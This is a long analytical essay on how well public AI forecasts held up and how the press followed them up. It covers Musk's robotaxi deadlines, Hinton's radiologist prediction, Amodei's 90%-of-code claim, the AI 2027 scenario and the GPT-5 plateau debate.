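Musk's deadlines may be the most thoroughly checked forecasts in the history of AI, so Marcus would be mistaken if he meant that nobody keeps track of them. The car site Jalopnik published a slide show of what it described as every instance of Musk promising self-driving cars, starting in 2013. Gizmodo included his April 2024 AI forecast in a feature on his worst predictions well before the deadline, and conceded that readers would have to wait and see. In June 2026, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) reviewed targets that had been wrong "for about a decade". A commercial tracker from Hudson Labs (2026) grades 151 of his predictions about Tesla. The articles are at step 3 on the four-step scale of follow-up. No outlet is known to have taken step 4, which is adding the outcome to its original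 story.

Fortune's coverage of Musk's predictions was uneven. It carried the two-year forecast in 2015. In March 2022 Fortune (2022) looked back at a range of his predictions, including the 2014 warning about AI. Ten weeks later it published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, in which Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) disputed Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029 and reminded readers that the self-driving taxis he had promised "still aren't here". In April 2024 it ran Morris's story under a headline that simply repeated the new prediction.

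Newsrooms do publish follow-ups on Musk, but usually as separate features, on sites for car enthusiasts or in opinion columns. Someone who sees only the short news item gets the new date without the old ones, unless a reporter like 刘 includes them. Marcus is probably right that most short items leave them out. Several from 2026 do, but that is too few articles to establish a rate. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing* offers one reason. After Musk posted about possibly banning Apple devices, dozens of journalists wrote nearly the same article because it would attract search traffic. Such items have to be published quickly, and looking up what Musk said in 2019 takes time.

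Courts and regulators have also dealt with Musk's forecasts, without quite ruling on whether they were accurate. In February 2023 Tesla investors sued, alleging that he had committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on, and dismissed the case in September 2024, leaving the investors free to file again. Newspapers had printed the same statements as predictions with dates. Jalopnik reported that Tesla's lawyers had made a similar argument elsewhere, calling the "self-driving" part of the product's name merely aspirational.

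In January 2021, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. In March, Car and Driver reported that Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles its Full Self-Driving software was not capable of autonomous driving. Reporters could test Musk's forecast against the company's more sober account to the regulator, without waiting for the deadline or finding an outside expert.

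### Driverless cars in December 2026

Tesla now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its service began with ten to twelve cars in Austin and took more than a year to operate there without monitors. On 20 August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) called it "slow going". But *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September.

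*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, by Kothari, reports that the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by early December, and that a crowd-sourced tracker counted more than 1,300 vehicles. Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles included trips with a supervisor on board. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a supervisor, and the version of Full Self-Driving sold to Tesla owners requires the driver to keep watching the road.

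Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is well ahead of Tesla. It opened to the public in parts of Phoenix in 2020, the year Musk had set for his million robotaxis.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Where it operates | Eight cities without a supervisor, in two states | 14 cities in early September |
| Vehicles | More than 1,300 | More than 3,600, by adding up estimates for each city |
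| Autonomous miles | 10 million, possibly including supervised ones | More than 200 million by August |

The city count comes from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The fleet estimates are Bloomberg's, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo has expanded since then. In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported a further expansion at the end of that month.

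California's regulator publishes the best figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But the same data show that nearly half the miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, and that Waymo's staff had to help a car remotely about four times for every hundred rides. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that year.

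A passenger in Phoenix can now get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at the destination, as Musk predicted in 2014. Waymo's passengers could do this within a limited area before his 2023 deadline, but Tesla's could not. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, but that did not mean driverless taxis were not coming. In 2015 Musk forecast something harder, a car that can drive itself on any road in any conditions. Neither company offers that yet, and both limit their taxis to mapped-out service areas.

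Kothari points out that Tesla's early growth has been much faster than Waymo's, which took ten years to reach its first 10 million miles. Tesla's growth would have to continue for some time to reach a million robotaxis, the number Musk promised for 2020. That number is now one of the targets in the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025, and the fleet of 1,300 is about 0.13% of the target.

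## Forecasts about two occupations: radiologists and programmers

Radiologists and programmers do many different tasks, but the best-known forecasts about them concerned one task each. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years or perhaps ten. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Those dates have all passed, and hospitals and software companies still employ radiologists and programmers. But AI now does much more of both tasks than it did when the two men spoke, so whether either forecast was right depends on whether it was about the task or the job.

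### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton made the forecast in autumn 2016 at a Toronto conference on the business uses of machine learning. He had worked on neural networks for decades, including the years when they were out of fashion, and was dividing his time between the University of Toronto and Google. Medical scans are images, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs.

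*Is the singularity near*, a page on a teaching site about MRI scanning, has the fullest version of Hinton's forecast. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, since it would get far more experience. He added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". The five years ended in late 2021 and the ten in late 2026.

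The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that neither objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which is useful because the advice does not follow from the prediction alone. Hospitals with a program that reads scans better than any doctor might still need as many radiologists as before if reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, if the law requires a doctor's signature, or if other doctors order more scans.

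Following the advice would also have been harmful. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and at the time the country had roughly 1,100 training places a year. If every programme had stopped admitting people in 2017, no new radiologists would have qualified from 2022 onwards, and the United States would have had over 5,000 fewer radiologists by the end of 2026.

### How the remark spread

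A short video of Hinton's remarks circulated widely. Radiologists and imaging specialists watched it at a regional meeting in New York in 2017, according to DOTmed, a trade publication for the medical equipment business. The podcast Data Skeptic repeated the forecast that year, with both dates. Hinton also repeated it, almost word for word, in an interview with the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee for The New Yorker, and radiologists shared the passage on the forum of AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

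Mukherjee's article, published within a few months of Hinton's original remark, included a forecast that the video lacked. Hinton told him that radiologists would move from perceptual work, which a well-trained pigeon could probably do, to more cognitive work. This meant the job would change rather than vanish, but the forecast was much less memorable than the coyote comparison.

Later accounts made Hinton's forecast firmer and broader. DOTmed quoted his five-year estimate but left out the ten-year one. A radiology trainee writing in The New Republic recalled Hinton predicting that the job "would be obsolete by now". A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* quoted both estimates accurately, but took them to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for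 a trained physician. Hinton had said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" but did not specify at what.

### The follow-ups

Critics checked the first deadline soon after it passed. In March 2022 Gary Marcus opened an essay in the magazine Nautilus with Hinton's remark and pointed out that no radiologist had been replaced. The New Republic's article came out in October 2024, the month Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics. Its author, who had been in college when Hinton spoke, was by then in the second year of the specialist training that Hinton had wanted to stop.

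The best-known follow-up is *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), which The New York Times published on 14 May 2025. Lohr began with Hinton's forecast, visited the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to see what had happened to its radiologists, and asked Hinton for his explanation. The article is a strong example of step 3 on the four-step scale of follow-up, although it appeared more than three years after the first deadline.

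Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* repeated Lohr's main figures. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, when Hinton made his prediction. The American College of Radiology expected the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Neither figure shows rapid national growth, because the first comes from one famous, wealthy hospital and the second works out to less than 1% a year.

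Figures on vacancies and pay are better evidence of demand. In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that vacancy rates in American radiology were at record highs and that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. If hospitals had needed fewer radiologists, pay and vacancies should have fallen. *Radiologists aren't going anywhere*, a summary of Lohr's story, adds a projected national shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists and other specialists by 2033, but the combined figure is weak evidence about either group alone.

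Lohr's story led the trade press to cover Hinton's admission, under headlines such as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The forecast's failure got a lot of coverage, but much of it depended on Lohr's reporting. AuntMinnie also overstated the forecast, reporting that Hinton had expected AI to do everything radiologists do within five years.

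### Hinton's explanation

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to do most interpretation of medical images, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a later conversation in which he said he had underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three. That would extend his original five years to fifteen, or until about 2031.

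Hinton moved his deadline, but he handled it better than most forecasters do, since he named the old date and admitted that he had missed it. His explanation also fits part of what he said at the time. More experience would help a program read images but not talk to patients, and his 2017 remark about pigeons shows that he had already thought about the rest of the job. But the explanation does not fit his advice to stop training radiologists. If he expected AI to take over only the reading of images, he had no good reason to give that advice, and his claim that "we've got plenty" of radiologists turned out to be wrong.

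### What the Swedish trial tested

The narrower claim, that AI would read scans better, has held up much better than the advice. In January 2020, within Hinton's five-year deadline, Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that their program outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in stored mammograms. The test covered one kind of image under laboratory conditions, and the radiologists could not do everything they would have done in a clinic.

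The most thorough test since then took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

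Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and didn't produce more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The usual method requires 200 readings for every 100 women. If the program gives its top score to ten of them, radiologists read those ten twice and the other ninety once, which comes to 110 readings. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% cut the researchers reported in their interim results. AI took over most of the second readings, but at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial shows that radiologists find more cancers with AI's help, but not how the program would do alone, because no group of women had their scans read that way.

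A clinic that did only breast screening, for a fixed number of women, would need far fewer hours of radiologists' time with this system. Hinton could fairly cite that as support for the direction he predicted. American clinics would save less time, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and screening is a small part of most radiologists' work. Many also use live images to guide needles and catheters, choose which scan a patient needs, and discuss difficult cases with surgeons. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* quotes John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist in San Francisco, as saying that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

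The number of scans has grown too, and radiologists have little control over that. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) explains that emergency and primary care doctors order most scans, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. A busy emergency doctor can also order a scan in less time than it takes to examine a patient fully. If AI makes reading a scan cheaper and quicker, these doctors may order more. About 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, so most had not yet felt its effect on demand for their work.

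### Amodei's forecast for programmers

Amodei made his forecast in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Another transcript, The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), is dated 11 March. Asked how AI would affect jobs, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 for 90% and March 2026 for essentially all.

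He was less sure of the second date than the first, and he did not say whose code he meant. It could have been Anthropic's, that of companies using the newest tools, or all the code in the world. In his next sentence he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, decide on the overall design, make new code work with existing code, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still did those things. But he also thought AI would eventually take over each of these "little islands", in programming and every other industry, though he gave no date for this.

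Amodei had a commercial interest in his forecast. Anthropic had released Claude Code, its tool for programmers, about two weeks earlier, and predicting that customers would soon hand most of their coding to AI also helped advertise its AI for coding. The writer Benjamin Todd suggests discounting dates given by leaders of AI companies, a group that includes Amodei.

Business Insider said in a headline that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code that software developers had been in charge of. The story explained that developers would still have a role in the near term, because somebody had to give the models their design features and conditions. People who saw only the headline missed this qualification, which made the forecast compatible with developers keeping their jobs. The phrase "in charge of" made the omission worse, because Amodei had said that programmers would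 stay in charge of the design.

### September 2025 and March 2026

When the six months were up, the technology site Futurism reported that Amodei's prediction had not come true, and noted in the headline that exactly six months had passed. Few forecasts are checked so promptly. This one had a close, specific deadline, so an editor could check it with only a rough idea of how programmers were working.

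Amodei defended himself the next month at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought he had been wrong, but that AI was already writing 90% of the code within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. He also said this did not reduce the need for engineers, who could concentrate on the hardest tenth of the code and on checking the rest. But in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code.

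The result therefore depends heavily on whose code counts.

| Whose code | Around the first deadline, September 2025 | Around the second, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 90%, by Amodei's account in October | 70% to 90%, by a spokesperson's account in January |
| Google's new code | 50% in autumn 2025 | 75% in April |
| Professional programmers' in general | An average of 42% for 2025, by their own estimates | Nobody has measured it |

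The Google figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The 42% comes from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). It includes code that AI "significantly assisted" as well as code it generated, so AI wrote less than 42% outright. None of these organisations published a way for outsiders to check its number.

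Amodei missed both deadlines if "the code" means all code, as most people would read it. He later applied the forecast only to his own company's code. By that measure he met the first deadline or came close, but he still missed the second, because people wrote a tenth of the code even at the top of the spokesperson's range. He could have avoided the dispute by naming his company in March 2025. As with Hinton, listeners learned of the narrower meaning only after the forecast had failed under the wider one.

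In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI writing 90% of the lines of code was a very weak criterion. People had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, and he said the two claims were very different. In the steps he described between them, AI might write 90% of the code, then all of it, then do 90% of the whole job, including testing and setting up computers, and then all of the job as it exists today. Even then, he said, engineers might find new work at a higher level. His distinction is sound, and it means the figure in the 2025 headlines was a much less dramatic claim than it appeared.

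### How AI can write 90% of the lines while people direct the work

In a hypothetical software team, programmers and AI together make 100 changes to a program in a week, totaling 10,000 lines. Each change is a set of edits added to the program as a unit.

| Kind of change | Number | Lines written by AI | Lines written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds and fixes a routine problem without help | 12 | 600 | 0 |
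| A person says what to build and corrects AI's course, and AI writes all the code | 68 | 6,800 | 0 |
| A person and AI both write code | 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

AI wrote 90% of the lines, as in Amodei's forecast, but a person steered or contributed to 88 of the 100 changes. If AI had also written the remaining 1,000 lines, its share would have been 100%, and people could still have directed the same 88 changes. Counting lines may also overstate AI's contribution, because a program can be longer than it needs to be. If a person could have done the AI's work in half as many lines, AI's share of the useful code would be 4,500 lines out of 5,500, or about 82%.

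Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported similar figures in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code (the code that runs its working systems), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that its AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

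Automating most of the coding does not necessarily speed up a programmer's whole job by much. For example, if a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI cuts that to two, the same work takes 26 hours. But if checking the AI's code adds six hours, the total is 32, and output rises by only a quarter.

Programmers at Google have described this problem. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in its cloud business, wrote that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, after a large new feature produced an enormous set of changes to check. An employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* listed slow testing and waits for human reviewers among the new delays. By October 2026 the same complaint had appeared in the general technology press, where Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*,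 called review the next bottleneck.

The Swedish program reduced radiologists' workload because it read images they would have read anyway. In programming, however, AI can produce far more code than people would have written, which gives reviewers more to read.

### The miss and the late near-fulfilment

Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code got plenty of coverage in April 2026. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) compared this with the company's earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn, and reported that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI-generated*, on a site for software engineers, more precisely reported that Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they submitted. Meta could meet that target with AI writing well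 under 75% of its code overall. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* said in its first sentence that human developers reviewed the code.

These stories gave the number at least as much prominence as Futurism had given the miss. But they presented it as news about Google, and their headlines and openings compared it with Google's own past rather than with Amodei's forecast, which had been in the headline about the miss. Someone who had read in September that Amodei was wrong would have had to make the connection themselves to see that, seven months later, a company many times the size of Anthropic was most of the way to the level he forecast. A few articles can't show that this pattern is usual, but it is the opposite of the common complaint that the press reports bold forecasts and ignores their failures.

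Reporters had a reasonable excuse, since Google's 75% was below the forecast 90% and covered only one company's code. Unlike a missed deadline, a forecast that comes true late has no known date attached, and nobody measures the industry-wide share that would show when this one had come true. EconoTimes pointed out the lack of such a measurement in October, six months after the first reports of Google's figure.

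## Two opposite forecasts from 2025: superhuman AI by 2027 and a plateau after GPT-5

In April 2025 five writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and far surpasses human researchers. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5, and several well-known publications suggested that AI was no longer getting much better. Neither forecast has missed a deadline, because the scenario's main events fall in 2027 and the plateau stories gave no date. But both implied how fast AI would improve over the following year, which can now be checked.

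### A scenario set in its authors' most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. In 2025 OpenBrain's AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. According to *Our first project*, a summary by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, AI automates all coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, happens in late 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI takes over and one that is "utopia (sort of)".

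Most scenario writers say they aren't trying to predict the future, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and filled the story with numbers that readers could check. They were less sure of the later parts. The AI Futures Project, on a page about its war games, describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that is close to "a robust prediction", because governments might then start to intervene.

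The date in the title was the year the authors thought most likely, known in statistics as the mode. It was not their median, the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. An invented set of beliefs shows how far apart the two can be:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 17% | 22% |
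| 2028 | 15% | 37% |
| 2029 | 13% | 50% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 50% | |

The most likely single year for AGI is 2027, but the median forecast is the end of 2029. Someone with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still bet against AGI arriving by the end of it. The most likely year comes before the median because AGI can't arrive much earlier than now but could arrive decades later.

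In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that several team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

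In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, but they kept 2027 because everyone on the team still considered it one of the most likely years.

### Reports of a delay, but not of its reversal

Readers could easily miss this distinction because the scenario's title was a date, its introduction called the story "our best guess", and the sentence about medians was in a footnote. On 22 November 2025 the authors moved the explanation into the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings".

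DIGIT, a technology trade publication, reported at the launch that the scenario "predicts" AI capable of automating AI research within two years. That was a fair reading of the main text. When the host of a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare asked what kind of future to expect, Kokotajlo replied that the scenario was "just one of many possible futures", though it was the one that seemed most likely to the team.

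AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Irish Examiner reported the change in January 2026 in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, an article probably taken from The Guardian. The article explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a longer wait, but its headline made a revised estimate about computer programming sound like the postponement of a scheduled catastrophe.

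The change in the model also overstated how much the forecasters' own views had changed. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 all along, because he had not trusted the original model's estimate of December 2028.

During 2026 the forecasts moved back. The updates use two milestones. The first, an "automated coder", is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second and harder one, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

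| Date of update | Forecast | Known newspaper coverage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 | The January 2026 story |
| 2 April 2026 | It moves to mid-2028 | None |
| 16 August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | None |
| 10 November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They gave several reasons, mainly that AI had been improving at programming faster than they expected.

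The November change, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. It was a response to a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

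There are good reasons to be cautious about the new date. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Under the team's most aggressive model, a 1.7-fold effect by November had less than a 4% chance, so either something very unusual had happened or the model was wrong, and the team could not work out why. The team also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made errors. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant acceleration in its own AI research. The team also wants AI companies to pause, or at least slow down, which is easier to argue for if the danger is close.

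The November update did get attention from people who follow AI closely. The newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions eight days later, including a section on the many sceptics. Newspapers may still cover the update, since it is less than a month old, but they have had longer to cover the ones from April and August. Anyone who relied on the January story would still think the forecasters had decided there was more time.

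### The authors grade themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the team's own scenario. It put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, lasts all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors thought it would take somewhat longer than that, because companies could not keep adding computers and staff at the same rate.

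Individual results varied widely around the average. The team had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, projected over a year) was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. But investors did not value the company at $500 billion until October, four months later than forecast.

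In grading its own forecasts, the team chose a method that lowered the headline result. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the team thought would count for too much, so it averaged by category. The team was less strict about the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Progress on that measure was slightly ahead of a typical path from the team's 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve, so the 66% figure is the fairer test of what the team told the public.

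In July Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the grading page raising the overall figure to about 75%. The August update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the method, and listed outright misses. In the story, China consolidates its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, and the leading American company secures itself against professional criminals. Neither seemed to have happened. The story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of about seven months.

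The scenario was most clearly too cautious about revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion a year, or 70% more. This is good evidence of how much customers would pay for AI, but weaker evidence that AI was about to replace AI researchers. According to the August update, revenue also depends on companies' profit margins and on how they divide their computers between training and serving customers.

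### What OpenAI said before GPT-5

The second forecast began as a reaction to OpenAI's promises. IEEE Spectrum (2025) traced the expectations to a January 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and that during 2025 AI agents would "materially change the output of companies". He had also predicted AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, which sets a deadline of January 2029.

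The long wait for GPT-5 raised expectations further. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from an AI education company's newsletter, The Wall Street Journal reported a delay in December 2024, and Altman offered an interim model, GPT-4.5, in February and announced another delay in April. When GPT-5 came out on 7 August, Altman called it "a significant step along the path to AGI" and compared it to having an expert with a doctorate on hand.

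AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025), published on launch day, reported that people were watching the release as a measure of whether AI was advancing rapidly or "hitting a plateau". This was a poor test, since one company's product can disappoint for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology. In GPT-5's case, OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, published misleading graphs and had technical faults on the first day. Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

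### Headlines about a plateau

Within about two weeks of GPT-5's release, New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, and The New Yorker published an essay titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" In the fullest report, *Is AI hitting a wall?* in the Financial Times, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote that a question was sweeping Silicon Valley: "what if this is as good as it gets?" They also reported that investors seemed untroubled and quoted people who expected further progress.

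Opinion writers were blunter, as were some smaller outlets. These are the main claims:

- Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who had also written the New Yorker essay, told NPR (2025) that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board".
- Gary Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the icon of reaching AGI by scaling (building ever larger models), "and it didn't work".
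- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the situation to the start of the 1980s AI winter. If investors decided that the bubble was overinflated, he said, things could collapse "really, really, really fast".
- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns from models trained purely on text, but no ceiling for systems that also learn from video.
- Futurism stated that "the tech really isn't getting better".
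- A column on a Bloomberg site, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, argued that the users' revolt had exposed "a plateau in technical development".

None of them gave a date or a score that would settle the matter. Russell's warning was conditional, and some headlines, including Calcalist's *AI plateau?*, were questions, which can't turn out to be false. Only the idea most of them shared, that AI would improve slowly from then on, can fairly be tested.

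Futurism supported its claim with a sentence by Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, but in the original article, The Conversation's *GPT-5* (2025), he was making a different point. He thought GPT-5 might mark a move away from ever more complicated models that nobody understands and towards AI that engineers can control, though he said it was hard to say whether this would lead to AGI. Futurism also cited Bill Gates, who had said in 2023 that this approach to AI had already reached a plateau. Models kept improving for two years after that, so his remark should have been a reason to doubt the claim.

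### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a detailed reply published the same month in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that people were judging GPT-4 and GPT-5 by different standards. They had compared GPT-4 with much older technology, because few rivals existed in March 2023, but they compared GPT-5 with models a few months old. OpenAI had released strong models in between, so users had already received much of the improvement.

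New Scientist had written that on many tests GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which tests he meant, he named two. On a general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored a few points more. Another 42-point gain was impossible because the maximum score is 100%. On a set of short programming exercises, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4 therefore cut the failure rate to a third of GPT-3's, while GPT-5 cut it to a fifth of GPT-4's, which is a larger proportional improvement.

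METR's "time horizon" avoids this problem because it has no maximum score. It is the length of programming task that a model completes at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a person would need. The figures below use a 50% success rate. The doubling times are calculated from METR's estimates and the models' release dates.

| Step | Time horizon | Growth | Months between releases | Time to double |
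|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33 times | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times | 29 | 6.1 months |

Obsolete conceded that the smaller multiple suggested a relative slowdown. But the second gap between releases was five months shorter, and after adjusting for that, progress was slightly faster than before. In *GPT-5*, another issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who similarly thought at the time that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Journalists could therefore already have checked the claim in August 2025.

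Obsolete's most serious complaint was that the Financial Times had cut short a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI. The newspaper quoted him as saying that it made sense for people to focus on applications instead of "more abstract ideas like AGI", but cut his next sentence, in which he said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". After Brundage objected in public, the newspaper restored the sentence but didn't publish a correction.

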